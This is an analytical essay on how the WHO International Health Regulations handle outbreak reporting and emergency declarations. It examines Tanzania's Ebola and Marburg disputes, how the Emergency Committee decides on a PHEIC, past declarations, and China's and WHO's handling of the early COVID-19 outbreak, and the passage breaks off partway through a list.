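Tanzania's deputy foreign minister summoned WHO's representative three days later. A government spokesman, quoted by Fumbuka Ng'wanakilala of Reuters, claimed that the representative had admitted having no evidence of Ebola in Tanzania. The spokesman added that WHO had agreed to follow the established guidelines if it wanted more information. A WHO spokeswoman in Geneva ruled out punishing Tanzania because WHO has no mandate to sanction countries.

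Other governments could do more. The United States told travellers on 27 September to take extra care in Tanzania, and Britain soon issued its own advisory, according to Africanews (2019). WHO had advised against restrictions on travel or trade. An advisory is milder than a ban, but it could still hurt Tanzania, which depends on tourism and had about 75,000 British visitors a year.

Accounts differ on how the health minister, Ummy Mwalimu, defended the government on 3 October. In Ng'wanakilala's report, she denied withholding anything and said that Tanzania had shared its results on 28 suspected cases over the past year, all negative. Africanews reports that she admitted not sending WHO the clinical reports on the two September patients. She argued that the Regulations required this only after a positive test, and that WHO had to be told only once there were 25 cases. The Regulations set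 no 25-case threshold, and Article 10 requires a state to give WHO the information it has about an event when WHO asks, whatever the tests have shown.

Tanzania may have been right that it had no Ebola, and WHO knew of no signs of widespread transmission. But without a second test or another diagnosis, outsiders could not check.

The restriction on official reports did not stop WHO from sharing the alarming information, because Tanzania had told WHO little and the information had come from unofficial sources. If Tanzania had notified WHO of a suspected case on the first day, WHO would have needed Tanzania's agreement, or one of the conditions in Article 11 to be met, before telling all the other states.

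### Tanzania and Marburg virus, 2025

The second dispute concerned Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola that often kills the people it infects. On 10 January 2025, WHO received what it considered reliable reports from inside Tanzania of six suspected cases, including five deaths, in the north-western region of Kagera. By the next day the count had risen to nine cases and eight deaths. Health workers were among the sick. WHO informed governments through the Event Information Site on 13 January and the public on 14 January (WHO, 2025).

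WHO had good reason to hurry. Kagera is a transit hub with heavy traffic to Rwanda, Uganda, Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and some of the suspected patients were in districts near a border. In its notice, WHO advised neighbouring countries to prepare to find, isolate and treat patients, and advised against restrictions on travel and trade.

Tanzania's health minister, Jenista Mhagama, replied that samples from all the suspected patients had tested negative as of 15 January (Reuters, 2025). As in 2019, WHO asked for further tests at international reference laboratories. This time the government changed its position within days. On 20 January, President Samia Suluhu Hassan announced a confirmed case at a press briefing with WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. *Tanzania Confirms Marburg Outbreak* (Cullinan, 2025) reports that Tedros released $3 million in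 emergency funds and that the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, committed another $2 million.

WHO (2025) counted two confirmed and eight probable cases in its notice of 14 February. All ten patients died, eight of them before the government confirmed the outbreak. The authorities declared the outbreak over on 13 March, according to CDC's *Tanzania 2025*.

The earlier denial may have been honest. The samples the ministry had tested may really have been negative, since 25 other suspected patients also tested negative before the announcement. But negative tests on some patients could not rule out an outbreak in which others had already died, and the minister's statement implied that they did. If WHO had waited for the government to agree, neighbouring countries would have lost another week.

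Late detection, however, caused more of the delay than secrecy did. The first known patient fell ill on 9 December, 42 days before the president's announcement, and 32 of those days had passed when WHO heard of the outbreak. WHO then took three days to tell other governments and one more to tell the public. A rule requiring WHO to share immediately would have saved three days at most, while earlier detection in Kagera could have saved weeks.

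The cases differ in too many ways to show that publicity worked in 2025 and failed in 2019. In 2025, Tanzania had a different president, the Director-General went there in person, and money was on offer. Most importantly, a laboratory found the virus, which made further denial very difficult.

### What secrecy gains and what it costs

The argument for confidentiality is that WHO cannot warn anyone about an outbreak it doesn't know about. In its 2016 statement, WHO said Articles 6 to 11 are meant to encourage states to share information before an international emergency. A ministry that can talk to WHO privately may get help while a cluster is still small. If every call led straight to a warning, the ministry might wait until it was certain before calling, and its neighbours would learn nothing in the meantime. Many respondents to Packer and colleagues' survey of focal points worried about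 confidentiality, which supports this argument.

The argument against secrecy is that it shifts the danger onto people who have no say in it. A nurse in Uganda who doesn't know about Marburg virus in Kagera may not wear gloves when she treats a feverish traveller. Her government could easily have warned her if it had known, and the Tanzanian ministry has no obvious right to keep that warning from her. This is a strong argument for telling other governments, but a weaker one for telling the public at the same time, because governments can brief hospitals and border posts without a public announcement.

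Private warnings can also harm the reporting state, which has little reason to consider them secret. Once WHO posts a notice on the Event Information Site, nearly 200 governments can read it, including all the state's trading partners, and any of them may close its border or leak the news.

Whether WHO should share more depends largely on how many reports it would lose by doing so. Suppose that 100 dangerous clusters occur, states report 60 of them under the present rule, and WHO warns the neighbours in time about a third of those, or 20. Now suppose that WHO must share every report at once, and states therefore report only 30 clusters. The neighbours get 30 timely warnings instead of 20, but WHO can help with only half as many outbreaks. Reporting would have to fall below 20 clusters, a third of its former level, before the neighbours got fewer warnings than they do now. The survey shows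 that officials worry about disclosure, but it does not show whether reporting would fall that far.

Both Tanzanian disputes began with unofficial reports, so they didn't test the restriction in paragraph 2 and can't supply the missing figure. A test would require an official report that WHO kept from other states. If that outbreak then died out, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The public record therefore has more information about governments that hid outbreaks than about those that reported them in confidence.

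A sensible compromise would be to limit consultation to 48 hours. The affected state could correct a draft notice in that time, and WHO could then send it to other governments in confidence if one of the conditions applied. The Review Committee's objection to short deadlines applies less here because it concerned ministries that needed approval to accept foreign help, and checking a draft for errors takes much less time. In January 2025, WHO notified governments only three days after the first reports.

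## How does WHO decide that an outbreak is an international emergency?

WHO can share a state's official report under certain conditions, one of which is that an international emergency, or PHEIC, has been declared. The Director-General decides whether to declare one under Article 12, after consulting the affected state. Until May 2026, the Director-General also always heard from the Emergency Committee first.

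### Three criteria and five considerations

Under Article 1, a PHEIC must meet three criteria. It must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Regulations do not define "extraordinary" or set a minimum number of cases. A risk of international spread is enough to meet the second criterion, so an outbreak can qualify before it leaves its own country.

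Many outbreaks could meet these criteria. The seven pneumonia cases in the river port are arguably extraordinary, the neighbouring country is at risk, and the two countries might well need to trace ferry passengers together. Two Directors-General could reasonably disagree about whether to declare an emergency over these cases.

A notification requires only two "yes" answers out of four, but a declaration requires all three criteria. In applying them, the Director-General must consider:

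- information from the affected state
- the decision instrument in Annex 2
- the advice of the Emergency Committee
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information
- the risks to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic

Article 12 does not rank these considerations. The risk to international traffic can be a reason for or against a declaration. If neighbouring countries are about to close their borders, a declaration with clear advice to keep them open might dissuade them, but it might also prompt the closures. Article 12 doesn't mention the affected government's likely reaction or the chance of attracting donors, although both have influenced decisions.

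### When the committee gives its advice

Suppose the river-port cluster grows to 60 cases by 20 March, and the Director-General concludes that it is an emergency. Under Article 12(2), the Director-General must consult the health ministry. If the ministry agrees, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee for its views "on appropriate temporary recommendations". If the Director-General and the ministry still disagree after 48 hours, Article 12(3) requires the committee to consider whether there is an emergency, following the procedure in Article 49. The Director-General makes the final decision after hearing the committee's advice, so the ministry can delay a declaration but cannot veto it.

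Under this wording, the committee has to advise on the declaration itself only when the state objects. For 17 years, Directors-General asked for that advice even when they didn't have to. According to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*, an account by WHO staff, the first committee met by teleconference on 25 April 2009, within 48 hours of the decision to convene it, to advise on whether influenza was an emergency. Later committees considered the same question before each declaration.

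Other provisions give this practice some support. Article 48 lists the existence of an emergency among the subjects on which the Director-General may seek the committee's views, and Article 12(4) includes the committee's advice among the five considerations. The better reading is that the Director-General must consider the committee's advice if there is any, and may act without it when the state agrees. Article 12(4) could be read to require advice first, since the Director-General cannot consider advice that nobody has given, but then Article 12(2) would have little reason to mention only recommendations.

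Tedros relied on that reading in May 2026, when he declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda after consulting both countries' health ministers. He told reporters that he was the first Director-General to declare an emergency before convening a committee (WHO (2026)). WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the formal determination, cites Article 12(2) and gives reasons under each of the three criteria. It also gives states detailed advice, but no temporary recommendations, because those have to go through the committee first. The committee met two days later and agreed with him.

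The World Health Organization's 2005 Regulations include few rules on how the Emergency Committee should reach a view. Its members elect a chair and, after meeting, prepare a brief report for the Director-General. The rules are much clearer for the Review Committee, which advises on amendments. It decides by majority vote, and members who disagree may attach their own report. The Emergency Committee has no such rules, so outsiders may not learn how many members disagreed or why.

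The Director-General also decides when the committee meets, chooses its members for each event and supplies its information. An expert who thinks an outbreak is an emergency cannot convene the committee. The Director-General can therefore delay a declaration by not calling a meeting or by waiting for a divided committee to agree.

### What a declaration changes

In law, a declaration lifts the restriction on sharing official reports and requires the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations. WHO may also offer the affected state more help, including an assessment of whether its control measures are adequate. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, treatments and other health products during an emergency. As part of this, the Director-General must assess what countries need and what is available, and publish the results.

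A declaration does not close a border, order a vaccine or release a fixed sum of money. WHO can pay for a response without a declaration, as it did for the Marburg outbreak in Tanzania in 2025.

The practical purpose of a declaration is to get governments to act. *Coronavirus* (Clift, 2020), a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, describes a declaration as a signal meant to mobilise money for poorer countries and research into vaccines and treatments. *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020), written by a member of that committee, emphasises the warning to countries with weak health systems. A poorer country may need outside money before it can prepare for a danger that a rich country with good laboratories may already have noticed.

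An emergency has no fixed end date. The Director-General can keep extending the temporary recommendations, but only until the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet WHO declared polio an emergency in 2014, and the polio committee was still meeting nine years later. A declaration that lasts that long can hardly convey urgency, but ending it might suggest that polio no longer matters.

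### The pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments require the Director-General to decide, for each PHEIC, whether it is also a pandemic emergency. Only a communicable disease can qualify, so a release of radiation could be a PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency. The disease must also meet four tests, which the European Commission's copy of the amendments lists.

| Test | Mpox in July 2022 | COVID-19 in mid-March 2020 |
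|---|---|---|
| Wide spread to and within several states, or a high risk of it | Met | Met |
| Health systems in those states unable to cope, or a high risk of it | Probably not met | Met |
| Substantial social or economic disruption, or a high risk of it | Probably not met | Met |
| A need for rapid, equitable and enhanced international action, involving all of government and society | Arguable | Met |

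The right-hand columns apply the tests to two emergencies that began before the new category existed. The first three tests require only a high risk, so the Director-General could declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals were full. In practice, a cautious committee may be hard to persuade that a disease will overwhelm health systems in several countries when it has not yet done so in any.

The new category has little legal effect. Berman and Sharma point out that the Director-General follows the same procedure as for an ordinary PHEIC and gains no right to extra information. WHO's new duties on vaccines and treatments apply to both kinds of emergency. The new category therefore mainly adds a name that the public will understand. This has some value, since few people know what a PHEIC is, and WHO had to use the word "pandemic" informally for COVID-19 in March 2020.

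It may also add confusion. Hemmat et al. (2025), who studied how emergency committees explain their advice, warn that the first test overlaps with the PHEIC criterion on international spread. Committees have interpreted that criterion inconsistently, and they could do the same with the new test.

### The lower alarms that governments rejected

Many critics had wanted an alarm below the PHEIC instead of above it. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee complained that the choice between declaring an emergency and not declaring one was "restrictive and binary".

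Berman and Sharma describe a proposed alternative with three levels. Level 1 would cover a high-risk outbreak in a single country, level 2 limited spread to several countries, and level 3 large clusters with continuing local transmission in several countries. The river port outbreak would reach level 1 while all its patients were still on one side of the border. Under the present rules, the Director-General would have to either declare the same outbreak an international emergency or give it no formal status.

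During the negotiations on the 2024 amendments, governments considered a simpler version called an early action alert. It would have let the Director-General, after deciding that an event was not yet a PHEIC, issue information and non-binding advice to help states prepare. Governments dropped the proposal before adopting the final text. Berman and Sharma connect this to governments' reluctance to share information and their fear of early trade restrictions.

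That fear is reasonable, because a nervous government could close its border as easily at level 1 as at level 3. A lower alarm could also give a divided committee an easy way to avoid the higher one. Even so, an early action alert would have been useful where experts agreed that neighbouring countries should prepare but disagreed about whether to call the outbreak an "emergency".

Some states also proposed regional emergencies, which WHO's Director-General or regional directors would declare. The Review Committee asked what these would add, since WHO had already used the PHEIC for outbreaks largely confined to one region. It worried that separate declarations would duplicate work, and governments left regional emergencies out of the amendments. Africa and the European Union had already created their own emergency powers in 2022.

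### Nine emergencies, and MERS

WHO has declared nine emergencies since the revised Regulations took effect. The table shows the number of days between WHO receiving the first report of each event and declaring an emergency.

| Event | First report to WHO | Declared | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Polio | No single report | 5 May 2014 | n/a |
| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
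| Zika and birth defects | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 94 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox, many countries | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |
| Mpox, central and eastern Africa | No single report | 14 August 2024 | n/a |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 |
| MERS | September 2012 | Never | n/a |

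The median for the seven emergencies with a clear starting date is 77 days. Some of these dates are open to dispute. The Zika count, for example, starts when Brazil reported an unusual number of babies with small heads, and would be several months longer if it started with the first reports of a rash. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence* dates the first alert to 5 May, ten days before a laboratory identified the virus. That emergency was still in force in late November, when Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026).

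A long interval isn't always a mistake. Some outbreaks start small and become dangerous much later, and if a Director-General declared an emergency for every one of them immediately, governments would soon stop listening.

MERS shows how long a serious disease can remain below the threshold. A committee met ten times between 2013 and 2015 and advised against a declaration each time. According to Hemmat et al., its main reasons were that nobody had established human-to-human transmission and that outbreaks seemed largely confined to hospitals and clinics. In 2015, one traveller returning to South Korea started an outbreak of 186 cases, which spread mostly through hospitals. The disease had clearly spread internationally, but the committee still did not consider it an emergency.

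The committee turned out to be right that MERS would not spread widely in the general population. Its decision not to declare an emergency is harder to defend under the Regulations, which require only a risk to other states and a potential need for coordination. The committee in effect required sustained spread outside hospitals, which is not one of the criteria.

### H1N1 influenza, 2009

In April 2009, American laboratories found a new influenza virus in two children in California, while Mexico was investigating severe pneumonia in young adults. The United States reported the virus to WHO on 18 April. A week later Margaret Chan, then Director-General, convened the first Emergency Committee and declared the first PHEIC on the same day.

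In a statement of only 217 words, the committee acknowledged gaps in the evidence but didn't explain why the event was extraordinary. It proposed that countries look more actively for unusual outbreaks of influenza-like illness, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. This precaution required little effort, and the virus might have been very dangerous.

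WHO also used a six-phase scale for influenza that was not part of the Regulations. On 11 June it declared phase 6, a full pandemic. That announcement activated contracts under which some governments had agreed in advance to buy vaccine. The illness turned out to be mild for most people, and many governments were left with millions of unused doses.

In 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and wasting public money. Journalists working with the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that experts who had helped write WHO's earlier influenza guidance had received payments from drug companies. WHO had also kept the names of the Emergency Committee's members secret. WHO said the secrecy protected members from outside pressure, but it also prevented others from checking their interests during the emergency.

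In 2011, an independent review led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of malfeasance, but criticised the secrecy about the committee's members and WHO's failure to properly account for severity in its pandemic phases.

The criticism that WHO overreacted is more convincing for the pandemic announcement than for the PHEIC. On 25 April nobody knew how severe the virus was, and the PHEIC committed governments to very little. By June there was better evidence that most cases were mild, but the pandemic phase depended on how far the virus had spread. Although the outbreak soon seemed to fade, it may have killed 280,000 people worldwide, according to a figure Clift cites.

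### Ebola in West Africa, 2014

Five years later, the same Director-General, Margaret Chan, was accused of acting too slowly. Guinea notified WHO of Ebola in March 2014, and the virus reached Liberia that month and Sierra Leone by May. Chan did not convene a committee until 6 August. It agreed unanimously that the outbreak was an emergency, and she declared one on 8 August. By then the affected countries had reported 1,711 cases and 932 deaths. An infected traveller had also flown to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city, and two infected American aid workers had been flown home for treatment.

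The committee agreed at its first meeting, so the delay came from the decision not to convene it earlier. In March 2015 the Associated Press published internal WHO e-mails and documents that gave some of the reasons. In June 2014 one senior official described a declaration as a last resort. A memo to Chan that month warned that the affected governments might regard a declaration, or even a committee meeting, as hostile and cooperate less with WHO. Officials also worried about the countries' economies and the coming pilgrimage to Mecca.

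Some of these concerns were legitimate. WHO needed access to patients and laboratories, and the governments controlled both. An announcement could also cause economic harm, as Peru had found after reporting cholera. But none of this made the outbreak less extraordinary or less of a risk to other states. WHO's officials had confused whether an emergency existed with whether announcing one would be convenient.

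If WHO officials feared offending the governments, they could have asked for their agreement through the consultation in Article 12. If the governments had refused, the question would have gone to the committee after 48 hours. WHO did not start the procedure, and so gave the governments more protection than the Regulations did.

In July 2015 an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam GB, concluded that WHO had delayed the declaration significantly and without justification. The panel recommended an intermediate alarm so that WHO could warn countries earlier without declaring a full emergency.

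Clift suggests that criticism over H1N1 may have made WHO more hesitant about Ebola. This is plausible, but the reasons given in the leaked documents mostly concerned the affected countries. Chan was also still willing to declare some emergencies, as she did over polio in May 2014, while Ebola was already spreading. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* attributes the polio decision to the international spread of wild poliovirus, and Ebola had also crossed borders.

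### Mpox, 2022

Mpox, a viral disease that causes fever and painful sores, had circulated in parts of Africa for decades before it spread through Europe and the Americas in 2022. Most of the new patients were men who have sex with men. When the committee first met, on 23 June, WHO knew of about 3,000 cases in 47 countries. The committee advised against a declaration, although some members disagreed.

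By the second meeting, on 21 July, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries and territories, but only five reported deaths. Nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Opponents pointed out that the disease was rarely severe and remained concentrated in one group, and some feared that declaring an emergency would increase stigma against gay men. Supporters thought the outbreak met the criteria and that the virus might become permanently established in new countries.

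On 23 July Tedros declared an emergency. He went through the five considerations in Article 12 and noted that the committee had not reached a consensus. He rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high only in Europe, so the declaration did not depend on the risk being high everywhere.

Hemmat et al. describe this as the first time that a Director-General overruled a committee on a PHEIC. That is fair if one goes by the committee's nine-to-six majority. But the committee had sent Tedros divided views rather than an agreed recommendation, and the Regulations give him the decision in either case.

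The two sides disagreed more about the purpose of a declaration than about the facts. Five deaths were too few if a PHEIC ranks the world's deadliest outbreaks, but mpox was a strong candidate if a PHEIC is a way to coordinate countries against a disease that is spreading in an unfamiliar way. The definition in Article 1 supports Tedros, because it mentions spread and coordination but sets no minimum number of deaths.

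The concern about stigma had some merit, since men who feared being identified might avoid testing. But it was a better reason to word the announcement carefully than to deny that an emergency existed. Many of the men at risk already knew about the outbreak and wanted vaccines.

### Mpox again, 2024

The 2022 emergency ended in May 2023, but mpox continued to spread in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A new strain appeared in the east of the country and by July 2024 had reached neighbours that had never reported mpox. Congo reported more than 15,600 cases and 537 deaths between January and mid-August.

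On 13 August, Africa CDC declared a Public Health Emergency of Continental Security. WHO's committee met the next day and unanimously supported declaring a PHEIC, which Tedros did immediately.

Africa CDC had obtained this power in 2022, partly because many African officials thought that global institutions reacted quickly only when a disease threatened rich countries. *From PHEIC to PHECs*, an article on Africa's role in global health, presents the power to declare a continental emergency as a pivotal development and describes frequent criticism of the membership of WHO's committees and how they reach their conclusions. But Africa CDC's own rules are vaguer than WHO's. The Africa CDC statute allows it to declare an emergency in close consultation with the affected states but does not define one, so its expert group had to develop criteria during the mpox outbreak.

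Africa CDC may have put pressure on WHO, but the order of the two announcements does not prove it. WHO had begun the procedure almost a week before Africa CDC's declaration, when Tedros said on 7 August that he would convene a committee. It would be more revealing if Africa CDC declared an emergency and WHO's committee then advised against one. Governments and donors would have to decide which body to believe, and the other might be less willing to raise an alarm the next time.

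### How consistently committees apply the criteria

Hemmat et al., in *BMC Public Health*, analysed all 101 statements that emergency committees published on ten events between April 2009 and November 2023, apart from some recent ones on polio. WHO declared seven of the events international emergencies. One researcher coded the statements by hand, and all three authors agreed on the main themes. The study builds on an earlier one by Mullen and colleagues, who examined 66 statements and found that committees often did not explain which criteria an event had met.

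The larger study reached a similar conclusion, and its examples show that committees treated the same fact differently in different outbreaks.

| Fact | Where it supported a declaration | Where it did not lead to one |
|---|---|---|
| International spread | Ebola in West Africa | Ebola in eastern Congo, June 2019, after cases in Uganda |
| Gaps in knowledge | Zika | MERS |
| Human-to-human transmission | COVID-19, 30 January 2020 | COVID-19, a week earlier |

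Such comparisons can exaggerate the inconsistency because outbreaks differ in many ways. Two cases of Ebola in a prepared country, for example, may be less worrying than ten in an unprepared one. A committee may also reasonably change its mind when cases appear in more countries, as the COVID-19 committee did.

The committee's decisions on the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo are much harder to explain. It met three times without recommending a declaration. It called the outbreak an extraordinary event and acknowledged that the disease had spread internationally, to Uganda, but argued that formal recommendations would not improve the response. A month later, it recommended a declaration after a case in Goma, a Congolese city of about two million people near the Rwandan border. Members also said that a declaration would draw the world's attention to the outbreak.

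The criteria include neither the usefulness of recommendations nor the need for attention. The need for attention might be relevant to whether a coordinated response is necessary, but if so, it should have counted at the earlier meetings too. The committee seems to have used the declaration to influence donors and governments, and to have withheld it while it thought this would do more harm than good.

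Worsnop and colleagues found that WHO's recommendations on travel and trade were often hard to interpret or to connect with states' obligations. This makes it harder for an affected state to show that a neighbour has gone beyond WHO's advice.

Committees have explained their advice more fully since COVID-19. Their statements averaged 1,020 words before the pandemic and 2,992 afterwards, and now regularly cover members' conflicts of interest. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria in detail and to publish its disagreements. But when it advised ending the emergency in May 2023, it relied on falling case numbers and the need for long-term management, and did not go through the criteria again.

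Longer statements show outsiders more of the reasoning, but they don't prove that it has become more consistent. The study used only public documents, so earlier committees may have discussed the criteria carefully in private. Its later period also includes only two new emergencies, too few to tell whether the change is a lasting reform or reflects the habits of particular committees.

*What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) compares two outbreaks from May 2026, one of Ebola and one of hantavirus, a rodent-borne infection, on the cruise ship *MV Hondius*. By mid-May the ship had 11 cases and three deaths, a fatality rate of 27%, compared with 33% among suspected Ebola cases. The ship's passengers came from several countries and had probably infected one another, yet WHO declared an emergency only for Ebola.

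Craig and colleagues explain the difference mainly by the potential for further spread. Hantavirus rarely passes between people, whereas Ebola was spreading in a conflict zone and in cities, and there was no approved vaccine for that species of the virus. These differences fit the legal criteria well. They also mention politics and the memory of the West African epidemic, but they don't show that either changed the decision, since the medical differences were enough to explain it.

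Hemmat et al. recommend that WHO adopt a standard interpretation of the criteria. They also suggest reserving "extraordinary" for pandemic emergencies and using "unusual or unexpected" for ordinary PHEICs, which would probably require another amendment. A simpler change would be for each committee to answer the three questions separately, record how many members disagreed on each, and put any concerns about the effects of a declaration in a separate part of its statement. In June 2019, the committee on Ebola in Congo would then have had to say which criteria it thought the outbreak did not meet.

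## Why did WHO wait until 30 January 2020 to declare COVID-19 an emergency?

WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency 30 days after it first heard of the outbreak, much sooner than the median of 77 days for its emergencies. Critics still fiercely criticized the declaration as late, because the virus spread so quickly. WHO, the Chinese government and officials in Wuhan all lost time, but critics have often blamed only one of them for the whole delay.

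### A notice on a website, 31 December to 5 January

On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan by three routes, none of which was a message from the Chinese government. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of outside experts that WHO set up at its member states' request, traced them in its main report, *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). On 30 December, Wuhan's health commission had sent hospitals two urgent notices about the cases, and a Chinese business publication reported one of them the next morning. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the news and e-mailed WHO for more information. ProMED, the public e-mail service for outbreak reports, posted a machine translation of the article, which WHO's scanning system picked up. That afternoon, the commission published a bulletin about 27 cases,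 and WHO's office in China noticed it.

In June 2020, WHO (2020) revised its April timeline to state that its own office had found the bulletin on the commission's website. Many accounts say instead that China reported the outbreak to WHO that day, including *Timeline* (Xu, 2020), a chronology in an Australian journal, and *From outbreak to pandemic*, a news summary of the April timeline. The difference matters legally because a city that posts a bulletin online has not notified WHO under Article 6. WHO was dealing with an unofficial report under Article 9 and had to ask China to verify it.

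WHO's regional office asked China for more information on 1 January, and WHO's representative in China repeated the request the next day. On 3 January Chinese officials gave WHO their first account, at a technical briefing and by e-mail. They described 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill.

Whether China met the 24-hour deadline in Article 10 depends on which of WHO's messages counts as the request for verification. The Independent Panel dates the formal request to 3 January, and China answered it that day. If the message of 1 January counts, China was about a day late. WHO could have avoided the ambiguity by invoking Article 10 at once.

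On the day China replied, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the disease, for spreading false rumours. *Timeline of China's COVID-19 Response*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also shows that a team from the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, had been in Wuhan since 31 December. The central government therefore had staff in the city while WHO was waiting for an answer.

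WHO told a network of partner agencies about the cluster on 2 January and posted about it on Twitter on 4 January. On 5 January it alerted all governments through the Event Information Site, its private website for states, and published a notice in Disease Outbreak News. The public notice included the Chinese investigators' preliminary finding that there was no evidence of significant spread between people.

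WHO spent three of those five days waiting for China's reply and two preparing the notices. The confidentiality rule in Article 11 cannot explain the delay, because the Wuhan bulletin was already public.

### The missing genome and the first case abroad, 6 to 19 January

By 5 January, three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, but none had published it. A laboratory needs the genome to design a reliable test, so until China released it, other countries had no easy way to confirm a suspected case. *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, explains how the delay happened.

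Shi Zhengli's team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full sequence by 2 January. The National Health Commission then issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of an unknown pathogen and to have four state laboratories identify it simultaneously. That is a fair reason to control samples of the virus, but not to withhold its sequence, which cannot infect anyone. AP also blames competition within the Chinese health system for the delay.

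Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had also decoded the virus by 5 January, and Zhang warned the commission that it was probably infectious. The laboratory sent the sequence to GenBank, an international database, but the sequence did not become public then. On 6 January, health officials in Beijing closed the laboratory of a scientist who had sequenced the virus, according to a later AP investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Politburo Standing Committee, China's highest political body, met the next day, and President Xi Jinping later said he had given instructions about the outbreak at that meeting.

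WHO announced on 9 January that China had identified a new coronavirus, but laboratories needed the virus's genetic sequence to develop a test. Zhang published the sequence on a website for virologists on 11 January, without waiting for the authorities. Government laboratories released theirs the next day.

Articles 6 and 10 of the Regulations required China to give WHO timely laboratory results, and a decoded genome plainly counts as a laboratory result. But the Regulations do not mention genomes or define "timely", and AP reports that WHO officials thought China was technically meeting its obligations. They were probably too generous, because China held back for over a week information that other countries urgently needed.

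Thailand was the first country affected by the lack of a published sequence. Airport officials in Bangkok stopped a woman from Wuhan who had a fever, and scientists soon found that she had a new coronavirus, but they had no Chinese sequence to compare it with. Thailand reported the case on 13 January, five days after she travelled and two days after Zhang published the sequence. Japan reported a case two days later.

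Once WHO confirmed international spread on 13 January, Article 11 no longer restricted the sharing of China's official reports. WHO could also have convened an Emergency Committee then.

The most damaging confusion arose on 14 January, when WHO said at a press briefing that limited spread between people was certainly possible, but reported on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found "no clear evidence" of it. Both statements were defensible, but many more people saw the tweet, and readers could easily take it to mean that the virus did not spread between people. On the same day, Chinese health officials warned colleagues in a closed conference call that they faced a major public health event.

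WHO could have judged the Chinese finding better with details of each patient. Investigators had concentrated on a seafood market, but later studies cited by the Independent Panel linked only 55% to 66% of the early confirmed cases to it. The other patients must have caught the virus elsewhere, probably from other people. China gave WHO a more complete list of cases on 16 January. Three days later, WHO's regional office announced evidence of limited spread between people.

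### A divided committee, 20 to 23 January

On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and that health workers were among the sick. WHO staff were in Wuhan that day and the next for a visit China had agreed to on 15 January. By 21 January there were 278 confirmed cases worldwide, according to UN Geneva, and WHO announced that its Emergency Committee would meet the following day.

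The 15 members met by teleconference. Didier Houssin, a former head of France's health directorate, chaired the meeting, and officials from China, Japan, Thailand and South Korea briefed the members. After four and a half hours the members were split, and Tedros asked them to meet again the next day.

At that evening's press briefing (Rev, *World Health Organization Coronavirus Update Transcript*, 2020), a reporter from *Science* said the outbreak already seemed to meet the criteria and asked why the committee had hesitated. Houssin answered that the Chinese data on how severe the disease was and how easily it spread were too imprecise.

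Earlier in the briefing, Michael Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, had described the criteria as whether an event was unusual, whether the disease had crossed borders and perhaps then spread locally, and whether it had disrupted travel and trade or was likely to. These criteria are closer to the questions in Annex 2 than to the definition of a PHEIC, which does not require local spread abroad.

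Reporters also asked whether the virus was passing down long chains of people. Ryan and his colleague Maria Van Kerkhove said they had seen no evidence of third- or fourth-generation cases, in which each patient caught the virus from the one before. The next day Chinese officials told the committee about fourth-generation cases in Wuhan and second-generation cases elsewhere. The members also saw an early estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others, and an outbreak grows when that figure is above one.

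Within a day, therefore, the committee received much of the evidence it might have been justified in waiting for. It also knew that China had begun to seal off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million people. Houssin told reporters that, according to the Chinese authorities, the travel restrictions were "not directly related" to a particular change in the city's epidemic (Medical Xpress, 2020). Accepting that account of such a drastic measure was remarkable, especially when the same officials had just reported a sharp rise in cases.

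The members still could not agree. WHO's timeline describes them as equally divided, but the statement WHO (2020) published after the meeting mentions only "divergent views" and gives no numbers. Those who opposed a declaration had four main reasons.

- **The evidence was incomplete.** The source of the virus was unknown, and so was the extent of its spread. Even the arithmetic was shaky: the statement puts deaths at 4% of cases, but 17 deaths among 557 patients is about 3%.
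- **There were few cases abroad.** The statement lists Japan, South Korea, Thailand and Singapore. It leaves out the United States, which had reported its first case two days earlier.
- **China was already acting.** Some members thought its measures might contain the outbreak.
- **The choice was too crude.** The Regulations offered an emergency or nothing, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert.

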